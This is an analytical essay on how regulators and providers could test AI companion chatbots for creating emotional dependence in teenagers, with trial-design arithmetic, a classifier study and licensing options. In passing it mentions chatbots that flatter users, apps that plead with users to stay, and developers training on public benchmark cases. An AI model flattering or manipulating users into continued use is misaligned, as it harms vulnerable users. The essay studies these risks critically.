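A classifier could look for signs of attachment in conversations. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, tried this for parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments such as a viewer's to a television character. They had the language model Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. In ten the user formed a parasocial relationship with the chatbot, in ten the chatbot was only sycophantic, and ten showed neither. Claude then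 judged each conversation after every message, voting five times.

| Votes needed to flag a conversation | Parasocial (10) | Only sycophantic (10) | Neither (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 flagged | 0 flagged | 0 flagged |
| At least three | 10 flagged | 6 flagged | 0 flagged |
| At least one | 10 flagged | 9 flagged | 3 flagged |

The unanimous rule made no errors on this sample, but the sample was tiny. With no false alarms in 20 harmless conversations, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Claude also wrote the conversations it judged, so it may have been recognising its own idea of a parasocial relationship. The examples were probably not subtle, since Claude flagged them after about two messages on average, and once after only the user's opening remark.

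The looser rules misclassified sycophancy as attachment, so if a regulator relied on them, a provider could lose its licence for flattery that had made nobody dependent. The method also uses about ten times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot, which a small company might not be able to afford for every conversation. The method looks more useful for finding test conversations that a person should read.

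### A test for "likely to create emotional dependencies"

The EU's proposed KIDS Act would tell providers to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh asks how a provider could test for harm that may emerge only over time. A randomised trial could test for it, but someone would have to decide several things that the Act's wording leaves open.

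| Part of the test | Choice in this example | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 13- to 17-year-olds who want to use the app and whose parents consent | Only teenagers who are already lonely |
| Comparison | The same chatbot without a persona, endearments or unprompted messages | No chatbot |
| Duration | 12 weeks | A school year |
| Measure | Share who cannot cut down and have given up sleep, friends or activities, at weeks 8 and 12 | Average score on a questionnaire |
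| Pass mark | The relational features raise that share by less than 2 percentage points | Any increase is a failure |

The measure follows the definition of emotional dependence as reliance that persists despite harm to the user. A teenager who loves the app and still plays football every Saturday would not count as dependent. Researchers would need to ask users about harms directly, and perhaps ask parents too, because users might not mention them to the chatbot.

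To allow for chance, suppose that the product passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase is below 2 points. Suppose also that 3% of teenagers become dependent on either version, so the relational features do no harm. For such a product to have an 80% chance of passing, the number of teenagers who must finish the trial in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.02² ≈ 1,141

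The figure 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing. If a quarter of participants dropped out, the provider would have to recruit about 3,000, roughly three times as many as took part in the MIT and OpenAI trial. A pass mark of 1 point would quadruple the number needed.

Setting the limit at 2 points is a moral judgement as well as a statistical one. If a million teenagers used the app, it could meet the standard while making almost 20,000 of them dependent. But if "likely" meant that most users would have to become dependent, nearly every product would pass.

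An average can also hide harm to a vulnerable minority. Suppose the features made an extra 10% of the loneliest 5% of users dependent and affected nobody else. The average increase would be only half a percentage point, and the product would have about an even chance of passing. A regulator could require a separate result for lonely teenagers, but the trial would then need as many of them as it would otherwise need participants in total.

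The choice of comparison matters just as much. Roeingh points out that consistently empathic and agreeable replies can make a chatbot feel like a friend even if it never calls itself one, and that Article 14 of the proposal does not expressly address the training that produces such replies. A version without the persona would still be as warm, so if warmth caused the dependence, both versions would cause it equally and the product would pass.

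Memory could count as either a risk or a safeguard. A checklist based on the proposal's general limit on memory would penalize a companion for mentioning something a teenager had told it the day before. But a test of crisis responses might have a simulated teenager mention suicide on Monday and ask an ambiguous question about pills on Tuesday. A chatbot without memory could easily fail that test. OpenAI tested Astra with a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. A provider could keep those signals and discard other personal details, as the proposal's safety exception seems to allow. However, a chatbot that asks about a user's despair the night before may also seem to care more than one that forgets it. The trial could settle part of this by giving memory to half of each group.

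Any such trial would be hard to fit between model updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, a 12-week trial of one version would end after the next was ready. The provider would have to update its product less often or rely on results from earlier versions, and the April 2025 update showed how much a model's behaviour can change from one update to the next.

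### Rare and severe outcomes

Even a well-run trial of this size would reveal almost nothing about suicide attempts or psychotic episodes. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users would have a severe crisis within 12 weeks anyway and that the companion doubles the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / (0.0002 − 0.0001)² ≈ 235,000

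The trial would therefore need about 470,000 people. The trial of 2,282 teenagers would have about a 71% chance of recording no crises in either group, even though the product doubled the risk. A company could then truthfully say that its trial found no severe harm.

If the trial ran for a year and the risk stayed constant, four times as many crises would occur, so each group could be about a quarter of the size. The trial would still need almost 120,000 people, and researchers would have to follow them for the whole year while the product stayed the same.

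### Monitoring after release

Only a released product reaches that many people. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so 470,000 people would be fewer than 1 in 2,000. OpenAI could give a new feature to a randomly chosen half of a group that size and compare the two halves for months. A companion app with 50,000 users is too small to run this test alone, but several small providers could pool their results if they used similar features.

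The comparison works only while some users still have the old version. OpenAI gave the April 2025 update to everyone in two days, which removed the comparison group. A slower release would have had little downside and could have produced much better evidence.

Providers would also have to measure something other than satisfaction. They could look for users who chat later and later into the night, or who repeatedly say they are leaving and then stay. These signs can have innocent explanations, such as a new job with night shifts, so a provider would need to follow up with questions about sleep and friendships. Severe outcomes are even harder to measure, because a provider sees messages but not hospital admissions. Linking the two would require health records, which few people would want a companion company to hold, so it would be better for an independent researcher to do this work.

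Outside testers can find problems that a company's own tests miss. In October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra improved in all six categories of its tests for users under 18. Comparing a model with its predecessor can show progress, but it doesn't show whether the product is good enough for a child, which is what parents want to know.

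### A minimum standard or a licence

Existing tests can support a minimum standard for how a companion behaves. An inspector could use simulated users to check whether an app pleads with them to stay or shows the other behaviour that a relational tier would count, and how it responds to a remark about suicide. These checks would take days rather than months, and the provider could repeat them after every update. They would apply to a small app as easily as to ChatGPT.

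The inspector would need to keep some of the test conversations secret. MentalHealthBench is public, and Transluce has released its simulated users and marking criteria. Publishing these materials lets other researchers check and improve them, but it also lets a developer train a model to do well on those particular cases.

Testing gives much weaker support to a licence certifying that a companion will not make people dependent. Bernstein's proposal for approval before launch would require something close to such a licence. Large companies could afford a trial like the one above, but it would have to cover each important version and still could not rule out rare severe harm.

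A provisional licence would fit the evidence better. A regulator could let a new companion that met the behavioural standard launch with a limited number of users and a comparison group, then expand if the results after several months were acceptable. The first users would bear some of the risk, so the regulator might reasonably start with informed adults and admit children only if the adults' results were good.
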